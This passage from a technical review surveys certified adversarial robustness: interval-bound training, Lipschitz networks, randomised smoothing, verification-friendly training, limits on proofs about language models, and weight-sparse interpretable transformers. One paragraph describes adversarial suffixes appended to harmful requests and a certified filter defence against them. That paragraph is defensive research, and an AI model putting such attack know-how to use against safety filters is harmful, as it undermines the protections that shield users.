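The second step makes robustness provable. The adversarially trained network at 2/255 withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of test images, more than any certified network in the benchmark, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within the time limit. The attacks fooled it on another 16% of the images, which it classified correctly when they were unaltered. Because the attacks found no weakness on the 72.4%, the certified accuracy of about zero mostly reflects how hard the network is to analyse.

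Certified training sometimes improves performance against attacks. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the TAPS network withstood attacks on 94.7% of images and the PGD-trained one on 93.8%. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) report in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that plain IBP also beat a strong form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations, with shallow networks and long training. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks were also more accurate on many kinds of corrupted digits, though they did worse when the brightness changed. So the loss of standard accuracy overstates the loss of capability for someone whose inputs will have the kinds of noise that certified networks handle better.

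Accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. In 2021, Shi and colleagues reported a verified error of 65.03% at 8/255, or a certified accuracy of 34.97%. CTBench's best figure four years later was less than half a point higher. On a test set of 10,000 images, a figure near 35% has a sampling error of about half a point, so this improvement could be chance. Standard accuracy at 8/255 rose more clearly, from 48.9% to 54.3%. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 52.9% to 64.4% over the same period, and standard accuracy rose from 66.8% to 78.8%.

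Some of the apparent progress also came from weak baselines. Going by the published results, the best newer method had 8.15% fewer certified errors than IBP on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3. With equal tuning, the difference was 2.48%.

### The whole trade-off curve

Each row of the table reports one network per method, but every method can produce many networks. For example, raising α in MTL-IBP usually makes a network easier to certify but less accurate on unaltered images. If one team tunes for certified accuracy and another for the sum of the two accuracies, the differences between their networks partly reflect those goals.

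Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare trade-off curves. A network is on the curve if no other network they found does better on one kind of accuracy without doing worse on the other. For each method and dataset, they tried 300 combinations of settings, with an automatic search that used earlier results to choose the next ones. Fast, approximate verifiers guided the search, and a full verifier checked a selection of the best networks. They used the same architecture as CTBench.

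Much of the accuracy that training for provable robustness seemed to sacrifice was actually lost to poor tuning, and many published results were well below the trade-off curve between standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better settings raised the standard accuracy of CTBench's CROWN-IBP network from 67.6% to 76.3% and its certified accuracy from 57.1% to 60.9%. On TinyImageNet, SABR's standard accuracy rose from 30.6% to 42.1% and its certified accuracy from 21.0% to 27.4%.

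Three networks from each set of curves show how much standard accuracy falls as certified accuracy rises. Each pair of numbers gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and largest change | Higher standard accuracy | Middle | Higher certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.96 / 64.11 (SABR) | 80.15 / 64.44 (SABR) | 79.87 / 64.54 (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.06 / 34.26 (SABR) | 54.18 / 35.27 (MTL-IBP) | 50.98 / 35.35 (IBP) |
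| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 42.10 / 27.42 (SABR) | 40.61 / 28.86 (SABR) | 39.75 / 30.67 (MTL-IBP) |

At 2/255, the right-hand network has 2.1 points less standard accuracy than the left-hand one and 0.4 points more certified accuracy. The right-hand network would look better in a paper that reported only certified accuracy, though most users would probably prefer the left-hand one. At 8/255, the last step lowers standard accuracy by 3.2 points and raises certified accuracy by 0.08. The trade-off is much better on TinyImageNet, where standard accuracy falls by 2.4 points and certified accuracy rises by 3.3.

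The left-hand networks also give a fairer estimate of how much accuracy is lost. Compared with CTBench's ordinary network, they lose 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 5.9 on TinyImageNet, where CTBench's best certified networks lost 12.5 and 12.0. At 8/255 they still lose 35.2 points. Tuning has halved the loss on TinyImageNet but barely reduced it at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled at this larger perturbation, where all four methods they tested, including plain IBP, belong on the combined curve.

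These estimates are somewhat optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, as is common in this field, so that their results would be comparable. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, the curves were almost always worse. The ordinary network also didn't get 300 rounds of tuning, which might have raised its accuracy a little.

Provable robustness also takes extra computing power, both during training and afterwards, when the networks are verified. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the curve unchanged, so most of the extra time had gone to images that didn't affect the comparison.

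### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are much more accurate than certified ones, so two projects in 2026 used them as teachers for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher while also training on its own objective. Here the student has the teacher's architecture, and an IBP term keeps it verifiable.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the teacher's activations just before the final layer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist raised standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. Standard accuracy rose by over two points on TinyImageNet and on a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with smaller gains in certified accuracy. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose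 by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher's output probabilities instead. Its method, AD-CERT, attacks the student and trains it to give the same probabilities on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. The training loss is a weighted average of this matching term and the IBP loss, as in MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 65.1% certified and 79.2% standard accuracy at 2/255, and 35.8% certified and 53.7% standard accuracy at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, it reached 28.2% certified and 40.1% standard accuracy.

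CC-Dist and AD-CERT differ mostly in how they trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy. With De Palma's settings, CC-Dist has 2.3 points more standard accuracy than AD-CERT at 2/255 and half a point less certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy grew to 5.4 points. They acknowledge that further tuning could narrow that gap, and De Palma's results suggest that it would nearly disappear.

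Careful tuning without a teacher does about as well as distillation. The left-hand SABR network at 2/255 has almost the same results as CC-Dist, and on TinyImageNet the tuned MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, at nearly the same standard accuracy. Nobody seems to have applied the full tuning search to the distillation methods, so combining the two might still give further gains.

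Distillation also leaves most of the accuracy gap between student and teacher. AD-CERT's students are 9.5 points less accurate than their teachers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 19.9 points less accurate at 8/255, and 6.7 points less accurate on TinyImageNet. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on the IBP loss on TinyImageNet, standard accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed because the verifier could no longer finish its proofs. Too much weight on the IBP loss therefore harms both kinds of accuracy, but too little harms certified accuracy.

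### Do the limits of interval analysis explain the loss?

The persistent gap at 8/255 might mean that IBP has reached a mathematical limit. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves one such limit for three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point has a different label from its neighbours. The intervals of radius 1 around the points touch but don't overlap, so a simple network can classify everything inside them correctly. But there is no ReLU network for which interval analysis can certify every box inside those three intervals. As in the |*x*| example, the output has to reverse direction, and interval bounds can't follow the reversal exactly.

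A stronger result holds for networks with one hidden layer, and it applies even when the intervals are far apart. If the points are 2 apart with alternating labels and the radius is α, such a network can't be certified on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. For a radius of 0.5, that is nine or more points.

Mirman and colleagues go too far when they present these results as explaining the gap between certified and ordinary networks. Baader and others had already proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error you choose, some ReLU network has interval bounds that match the function's true range on every box to within that error.

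As the reply to Tsipras and colleagues pointed out, images of different classes usually lie much further apart than the allowed changes. So there is a continuous function that equals +1 on the boxes of allowed changes around all the images of one class and −1 on the boxes around all the others. A network whose interval bounds are within 0.5 of that function's range on each box would provably classify all of those images correctly. The three-point theorem doesn't rule out such a network, because it depends on boxes that come arbitrarily close to touching. The other theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and the benchmark networks have seven layers.

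The 2020 theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network is small or easy to find. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Interval bounds may therefore still greatly reduce the accuracy of a network of fixed size, but the theorems don't give the size of the loss.

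Tighter bounds have limits too. With one input, CROWN-style lines can exactly bound any convex piecewise linear function, including |*x*|, if the network has the right form. With two inputs, they can't exactly bound even the larger of *x* and *y*. A network can compute this as *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the upper line for the ReLU gives a bound of (*x* + *y* + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that rewriting the network can't fix this for any method that bounds each ReLU separately.

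*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends the limit to methods that bound groups of neurons together. For some networks, even the best of these bounds is off by an arbitrarily large amount. However, adding a moderate number of carefully designed neurons, or splitting the input region into pieces, can make these multi-neuron bounds exact.

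The final verifier also splits the problem into cases, and with enough time it can settle any of these properties. The limits on a single pass of bounds therefore restrict the training signal, not the certified accuracies in the tables. They help explain why plain IBP loses so much more accuracy than SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255, where the newer methods rely less on tight intervals, but they can't explain losses that disappeared with better settings.

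The evidence at 8/255 is harder to interpret. Certified networks tend to fail on the same inputs. On MNIST at 0.3, none of six methods could certify 452 of the 10,000 test digits, whereas almost no digits would have defeated all six if the methods failed independently. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images may be hard to classify robustly, but the six methods could also share a weakness because they all use intervals. On CIFAR-10, there is direct evidence that higher certified accuracy is possible. SortNet, a network designed so that its output can never change faster than its input, certifies 40.4% of the images at 8/255, with a standard accuracy of 54.8%. AD-CERT is 4.6 points behind on certified accuracy and slightly behind on standard accuracy. Networks like SortNet were already known to do better than ReLU networks on this benchmark, so De Palma suspects that ordinary ReLU networks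 may be fundamentally limited at this perturbation size.

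## Are other ways of getting proofs cheaper?

SortNet is a Lipschitz-constrained network whose output can never change faster than its input. One run gives both an answer and a distance the input can move provably without changing that answer. Randomised smoothing instead runs a network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. Researchers can also train an ordinary network so that a verifier finishes sooner.

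Lipschitz networks need the least computation to certify, but they still lose a lot of accuracy on large photograph collections. Smoothing loses less accuracy on those collections but takes thousands of runs per image. Training for faster verification reduces accuracy very little on handwritten digits, but it does worse than interval-based training on photographs.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

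A network is *L*-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance *d* never moves its output by more than *L* times *d*. Distance here usually means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The previous section measured perturbations with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value.

Suppose a classifier gives each class a score, and the highest score beats the runner-up by a margin *M*. If someone moves the input by a distance *r*, the list of scores moves by at most *Lr*. The most damaging way to use this movement is to lower the winner and raise the runner-up by *Lr*/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2 · *Lr*. The answer therefore can't change within the radius

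*r* = *M* / (√2 · *L*)

With *L* = 1 and a margin of 0.6, the radius is about 0.42.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless *L* is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on it, but changing the photograph by about 0.07 removed that margin. A network with *L* = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

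The simplest upper bound on *L* is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. This can be as loose as interval bounds. In the earlier example, where a network computes |*x*| as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), the first layer turns *x* into the pair (*x*, −*x*), which is √2 times as long. The last layer adds the two numbers, which can stretch the pair by another √2. The product is 2, although |*x*| never changes faster than *x*. Designers avoid much of this looseness by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and activations that also preserve length, such as |*x*|.

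Training normally pushes matrices away from being orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changes the training step so that the matrices stay orthogonal, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. The table shows the results, in per cent, that the paper reports for its own design and for BRONet, a leading design from 2025.

| Network | Standard | Certified, by ℓ2 radius |
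|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: BRONet, 68 million parameters | 81.6 | 70.6 at 36/255; 42.5 at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-10: LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 at 36/255; 43.3 at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-10: LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 at 36/255; 55.8 at 108/255 |
| ImageNet: BRONet, 86 million, with generated training images | 52.3 | 40.7 at 36/255 |
| ImageNet: LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 at 36/255 |
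| ImageNet: LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for a larger radius | 41.0 | 22.4 at 1 |

LipNeXt's 92.7% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 91.3% of CTBench's ordinary network, but that network had only seven layers and was trained without generated images. An ordinary network with LipNeXt's resources would do considerably better. The loss of accuracy is clear on ImageNet, where ordinary classifiers passed 80% years ago. Training for the larger radius lowers standard accuracy by another 16 points.

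These radii are also small. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. A radius of 1 on ImageNet allows about the same change per value at the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels. But an adversary can instead use the whole 36/255 to move a single value by 36 steps.

Certifying an image with a Lipschitz network takes one run of the network, whereas the interval-trained networks needed a verifier that ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The proof still depends on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In the auditors' demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. A common way of estimating a layer's stretch also approaches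 the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the stretch and makes the certified radius too large.

Rounding errors are also a problem for ordinary verifiers. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules of the 2026 verification contest because the old tolerance for rounding errors could in principle have allowed both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it to count as correct.

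### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies parts of the input by each other, so the effect of a small change grows without limit as the input gets larger. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) rescaled attention, removed the usual normalisation layers and capped how much each weight matrix could stretch its input. They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured accuracy as the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly.

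| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 |
| None (ordinary model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 |

With a bound of 10, the model's loss is 1.77 nats higher than the ordinary model's, so it typically gives the right token about a sixth as much probability. Matching the ordinary model took four times as many tokens, which is roughly four times the compute, and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That bound is useless as a guarantee, because it would allow the output to move by 10¹⁶⁴ even if the input moved by only 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

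Even the bound of 10 guarantees little about how the model responds to a change of wording. Newhouse and colleagues cap the size of each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) at 1, so replacing a token can move the input by up to 2. The bound then allows the scores to move by up to 20, and raising one token's score by 20 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by almost 500 million.

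The bounds grow so quickly because the layers' contributions multiply, and the models are probably much less sensitive than the bounds suggest. On a large sample of text, the biggest activation in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. On an easier task, a small transformer trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 had a loss of 1.29, better than a published baseline's 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may be poorly tuned. So a model can have a tight bound and lose little performance on a narrow task, but nobody seems to have found a way to achieve this for general text.

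### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs a classifier on every copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If an adversary changes the image slightly, the distribution of possible noisy copies shifts slightly too, but it still overlaps almost completely with the original distribution. The share of copies assigned to each class therefore can't change much, however the classifier treats any individual copy.

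The exact limit uses Φ⁻¹(*p*), the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. It is 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is really a way of imposing a Lipschitz constraint: for any classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The gap between the top two classes can thus close at a rate of at most 2/σ. If their vote shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the certified radius is

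*r* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the vote stayed the same. But more noise hides more of the image, and if doubling it narrowed the vote to 70% to 30%, the radius would shrink to 0.52.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proposed this radius in 2019, measured the effect on ImageNet. Standard accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 37%. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt model has 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, both about 15 points lower than the much older σ = 0.5 classifier.

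Smoothing may not require any special training either. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model to remove noise from images before passing them to a ready-made classifier. They reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

Most of the extra computation happens when someone uses the classifier. Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares, so the certifier estimates them from a sample and allows for sampling error. Suppose it accepts a 0.1% chance of overstating the winner's share. Even if 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, it can only guarantee that the true share is at least 93%, which limits the radius to 1.5σ. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the limit rises to 3.2σ. Hu and colleagues report that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, which is why most studies certify at most 1,000 test images.

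This makes the guarantee statistical. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% error rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes far more noisy copies. I think they overstate how many more. When the vote is unanimous, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. The chance never reaches zero, but the GloRo audit suggests that software errors can be a bigger risk than sampling error.

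### Training networks that verifiers can handle

An exact verifier slows down mainly because of unstable ReLUs, which are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Each one can double the number of cases to check. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce this work by training networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs.

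They started with a small network trained against attacks on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel in the ℓ∞ norm. They then penalised large weights and set very small ones to zero, which leaves the verifier with fewer variables, and removed ReLUs that were nearly always on or nearly always off. Finally, they added a penalty for unstable ReLUs. If interval bounds put the input to a ReLU between *l* and *u*, the penalty is

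−tanh(1 + *u* · *l*)

The product *u* · *l* is negative only when the range includes values on both sides of zero, so minimising the penalty pushes the range to one side.

| Training, with each row adding a step | Standard | Certified | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
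| Rarely switching ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Penalty on unstable ReLUs | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

Solving became about 6,000 times faster, while standard accuracy fell by half a point. Most of the speedup came from the penalty on large weights, a standard technique that lowered accuracy by 0.17 points. The top row is less certain than the others because it covers only 100 images and allowed an hour for each instead of two minutes. The times also exclude the 4 to 10 seconds the verifier takes to set up each problem, so the last step saves much less in total than it appears to in the table.

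The trade-off is worse on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 8/255, the penalty on unstable ReLUs raised certified accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3% but lowered standard accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 31.3% to 26.8%, even though the network became easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

Larger networks were also harder to verify. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, a larger network withstood more attacks than the small one, but its certified accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 80.7% for the small one.

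Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, 2024) dropped the interval bounds. Their method searches for an altered image that changes the network's internal activity as much as possible, then trains the network to respond to the original and altered images in the same way. On MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.2, a verifier proved robustness for 46.3% of images on a network with 1.9 million parameters. With Xiao and colleagues' penalty instead, the same network reached 1.5%, and its standard accuracy was only 0.3 points higher. Combining the two methods raised the proved share to 88.5%. With changes of up to 0.3, the verifier proved robustness within two minutes for none of the images with the new method alone and for 38.9% with the combination. Interval-based training certifies about 94% for changes of that size.

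Better verifiers can provide some of this speed without any loss of capability. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents a verifier that leaves the network unchanged and looks for ReLUs that become stable after it splits the problem into cases. A more radical option is to build the network entirely from logic gates, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists among the designs that are easier to verify.

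### Comparing the methods fairly

Training a network for certified robustness in one norm may give it almost none in another. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks. One was trained for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and had a certified accuracy of 6.0% for ℓ2 changes of 0.5. The other was trained for those ℓ2 changes and had a certified accuracy of zero for those ℓ∞ changes.

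An ℓ2 certificate can also cover ℓ∞ changes, but its radius must be much larger than the ℓ∞ radius. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of √3,072 × 2/255, or about 111/255, so an ℓ2 certificate of that radius covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255 and would certify slightly fewer at 111/255, compared with about 65% for the best interval-trained networks. Its standard accuracy is more than 10 points higher than theirs, but it is also far larger and was trained on extra images. Covering ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 443/255, four times the largest radius that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

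The conversion can still be worthwhile for smoothing. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothed classifiers have achieved state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ accuracy this way.

Two of the alternatives can be compared directly at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because SortNet's Lipschitz constraint uses the ℓ∞ norm. Xiao and colleagues' network certifies about half as many images as SortNet, and far fewer than the best interval-trained networks. Their result is much older and comes from a smaller network, so the difference partly reflects general progress. Still, the best choice seems to depend on the norm. A Lipschitz design seems best for large ℓ∞ changes to small images, and smoothing for ℓ2 changes to large images if the user has the compute for the extra runs.

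### What can be proved about language models?

Proofs about language models are much narrower. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 contest, can process transformers, so software is not the only obstacle. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. Ladner and Althoff's proofs for GPT-2 cover only an SAE's reconstructed activations, not the text GPT-2 writes.

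Some stronger results cover very simple tasks. In 2024, Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They used their understanding of how the networks worked to shorten the proofs, so here interpretability reduced the computation needed for verification.

Other guarantees apply to a filter around the model. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed one against attacks that add a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. Their procedure deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the added string is no longer than the limit, one of those versions is the original request, so the procedure catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original. The proof is simple and works for any language model. However, the procedure requires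 one filter run per deleted token and gives harmless requests more chances to trigger a false alarm, and the guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter would miss even without the added string.

The kind of guarantee used for images is hard to apply to text, because even a tiny edit to text can change its meaning. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel changes by two brightness steps, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A faithful paraphrase, on the other hand, may replace every word. A model that provably gave the same answer after any one-word edit would have to get some questions wrong.

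Measuring distance between embeddings doesn't solve this. Most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any text, and a synonym may be further away than an antonym. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that what counts as "nearby" for a network depends on context.

Counting edits at least gives a distance that applies to real text. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz method that certifies, in a single run, how many edits a text classifier can withstand. Brute force could even prove robustness to a single token replacement. A 1,000-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 50 million variants that differ in one token, and a computer could test them all, but allowing two replacements raises the number to about 10¹⁵.

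It is also hard to define what to prove about a language model's output. An image classifier should keep giving the same label, but requiring a language model to keep giving the same text would be too strict, because many different answers to a question can be acceptable. It would be more useful to prove that the model never gives dangerous instructions, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "dangerous" that a verifier could check. If a second network classified the answers instead, the proof would show only that this network classifies them as safe.

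## What does it cost to set most of a network's weights to zero?

Proofs about language models cover very little of what the models write, so most attempts to make the models analysable aim for mechanisms that people can read. One way is to remove most of a network's connections by setting their weights to zero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in a dense network connects to thousands of others, while one in a weight-sparse network connects to only a few dozen, which a person might be able to trace.

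How much capability a network loses depends on how many of its weights are zero. A network with 50% to 75% of its weights at zero can match a dense one with less compute, at least when training text is scarce. When up to 99.9% are zero, matching a dense network takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times the compute. But the evidence that sparse weights make a network easier to read comes from models with about 98% zeros or more.

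### Training with almost no connections

Gao and colleagues train an ordinary transformer, similar to GPT-2, with one added step. After each update, they keep the entries with the largest absolute values in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can come back if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the share set to zero grows gradually over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. The method also sets three quarters of the activations to zero.

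The model keeps one part dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow another. Without this table, the model would use up scarce nonzero weights memorising common pairs. The training text is about 35 billion tokens of Python code written by OpenAI's own models, including 10 billion that are deliberately simple and repetitive. This code is easier to predict than general text, so the compute estimate comes from an easier problem.

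Each of the 20 test tasks is a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must add to a variable with either ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable began as a set or a string. To find the circuit for a task, a pruning program gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches while keeping the weights fixed. It looks for the fewest nodes that can do the task with a loss of 0.15 nats, which typically means a probability of about 86% on the right token. The program holds nodes that are off at their average activation. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

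### How the model closes a quote

The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP read two channels of the residual stream, one for single quote marks and one for double. One neuron detects quote marks, the other records their type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

At each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys at earlier tokens and copies the values from where the match is strongest. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark.

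Gao and colleagues checked some of this on ordinary training text. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for about four fifths of the query's effect. One node that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though they chose it as an especially clean example.

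The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Someone could plausibly find this mechanism by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. The other two circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand are harder to trace. The one that tracks a variable's type has 100 connections to the rest of the network. The bracket counter has 283, and 59 more components, which they left out of the description, have another 1,217. In the more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other work.

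### Smaller circuits or lower loss

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and a lower loss. Width helps partly because the position of a nonzero weight carries information. If the total grows from 100 million weights to a billion, specifying each nonzero weight's position takes about 3.3 more bits, so the network can represent more functions with the same number of connections. The connections also spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer.

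The sparse model's circuits are 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar loss, but the sparse model must be much wider to reach that loss. The extra width makes up for the accuracy lost to sparsity and requires more compute, because graphics processors normally multiply by the zeros too.

Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. More capable models would also have more complicated behaviours to explain. Even on optimistic assumptions, the researchers expect the circuits for these behaviours to be extremely large, and they think people may need automated tools to understand them.

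### Where the extra compute goes

In a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, a dense calculation does 1,000 multiplications for every one that affects the result. This alone could account for the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Gao and colleagues don't say how much of the estimate comes from hardware and how much from optimisation, but their appendix has enough detail to set rough bounds.

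Graphics processors can't use their fastest units on scattered weights. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the slower units that can handle scattered weights do about 60 trillion. Skipping 999 of every 1,000 multiplications would therefore make a matrix product at most about 60 times faster, rather than 1,000. Gao and colleagues found the slower units worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. If the two kinds of units take equal time near 1%, the speedup at 0.1% is closer to 10 times.

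Better chips would help only to a point. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

Current processors can speed up one kind of sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. In theory this could double the speed, as *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) explains, but Gao and colleagues generally got less than that. Because the pattern is designed for half the weights being zero, it also can't exploit 99.9% zeros. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents code that speeds up training and use on Nvidia processors by skipping irregularly placed zeros, but these zeros are in the activations, so the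 code wouldn't directly solve the problem of scattered weights.

Computing the weight updates is the larger obstacle to faster training. Each weight matrix takes part in three products of about equal size: one computes the layer's output, one passes the error back to the previous layer, and one computes how each weight should change. Sparse weights reduce the work in the first two. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and the method needs the result for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which weights to keep. Even if the first two products took no time, training would be only about three times faster.

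Removing the weights gradually also limits the savings. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to almost nothing over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. The optimiser also stores running averages of past changes for every weight, and discarding most of these averages hurt the results. Many neurons stop responding to anything, which wastes part of the computation.

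Some of these problems look fixable. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues removed the weights within the first few steps and reached a similar final loss. They also suggest reselecting which weights to keep only occasionally, instead of after every step. But they chose to keep their code easy to change rather than fast, so the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times reflects an unoptimised research method. Hardware causes most of the inefficiency in running a finished model, but faster sparse arithmetic would save little during training until the optimisation changes too.

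### Does the model use the circuits that pruning finds?

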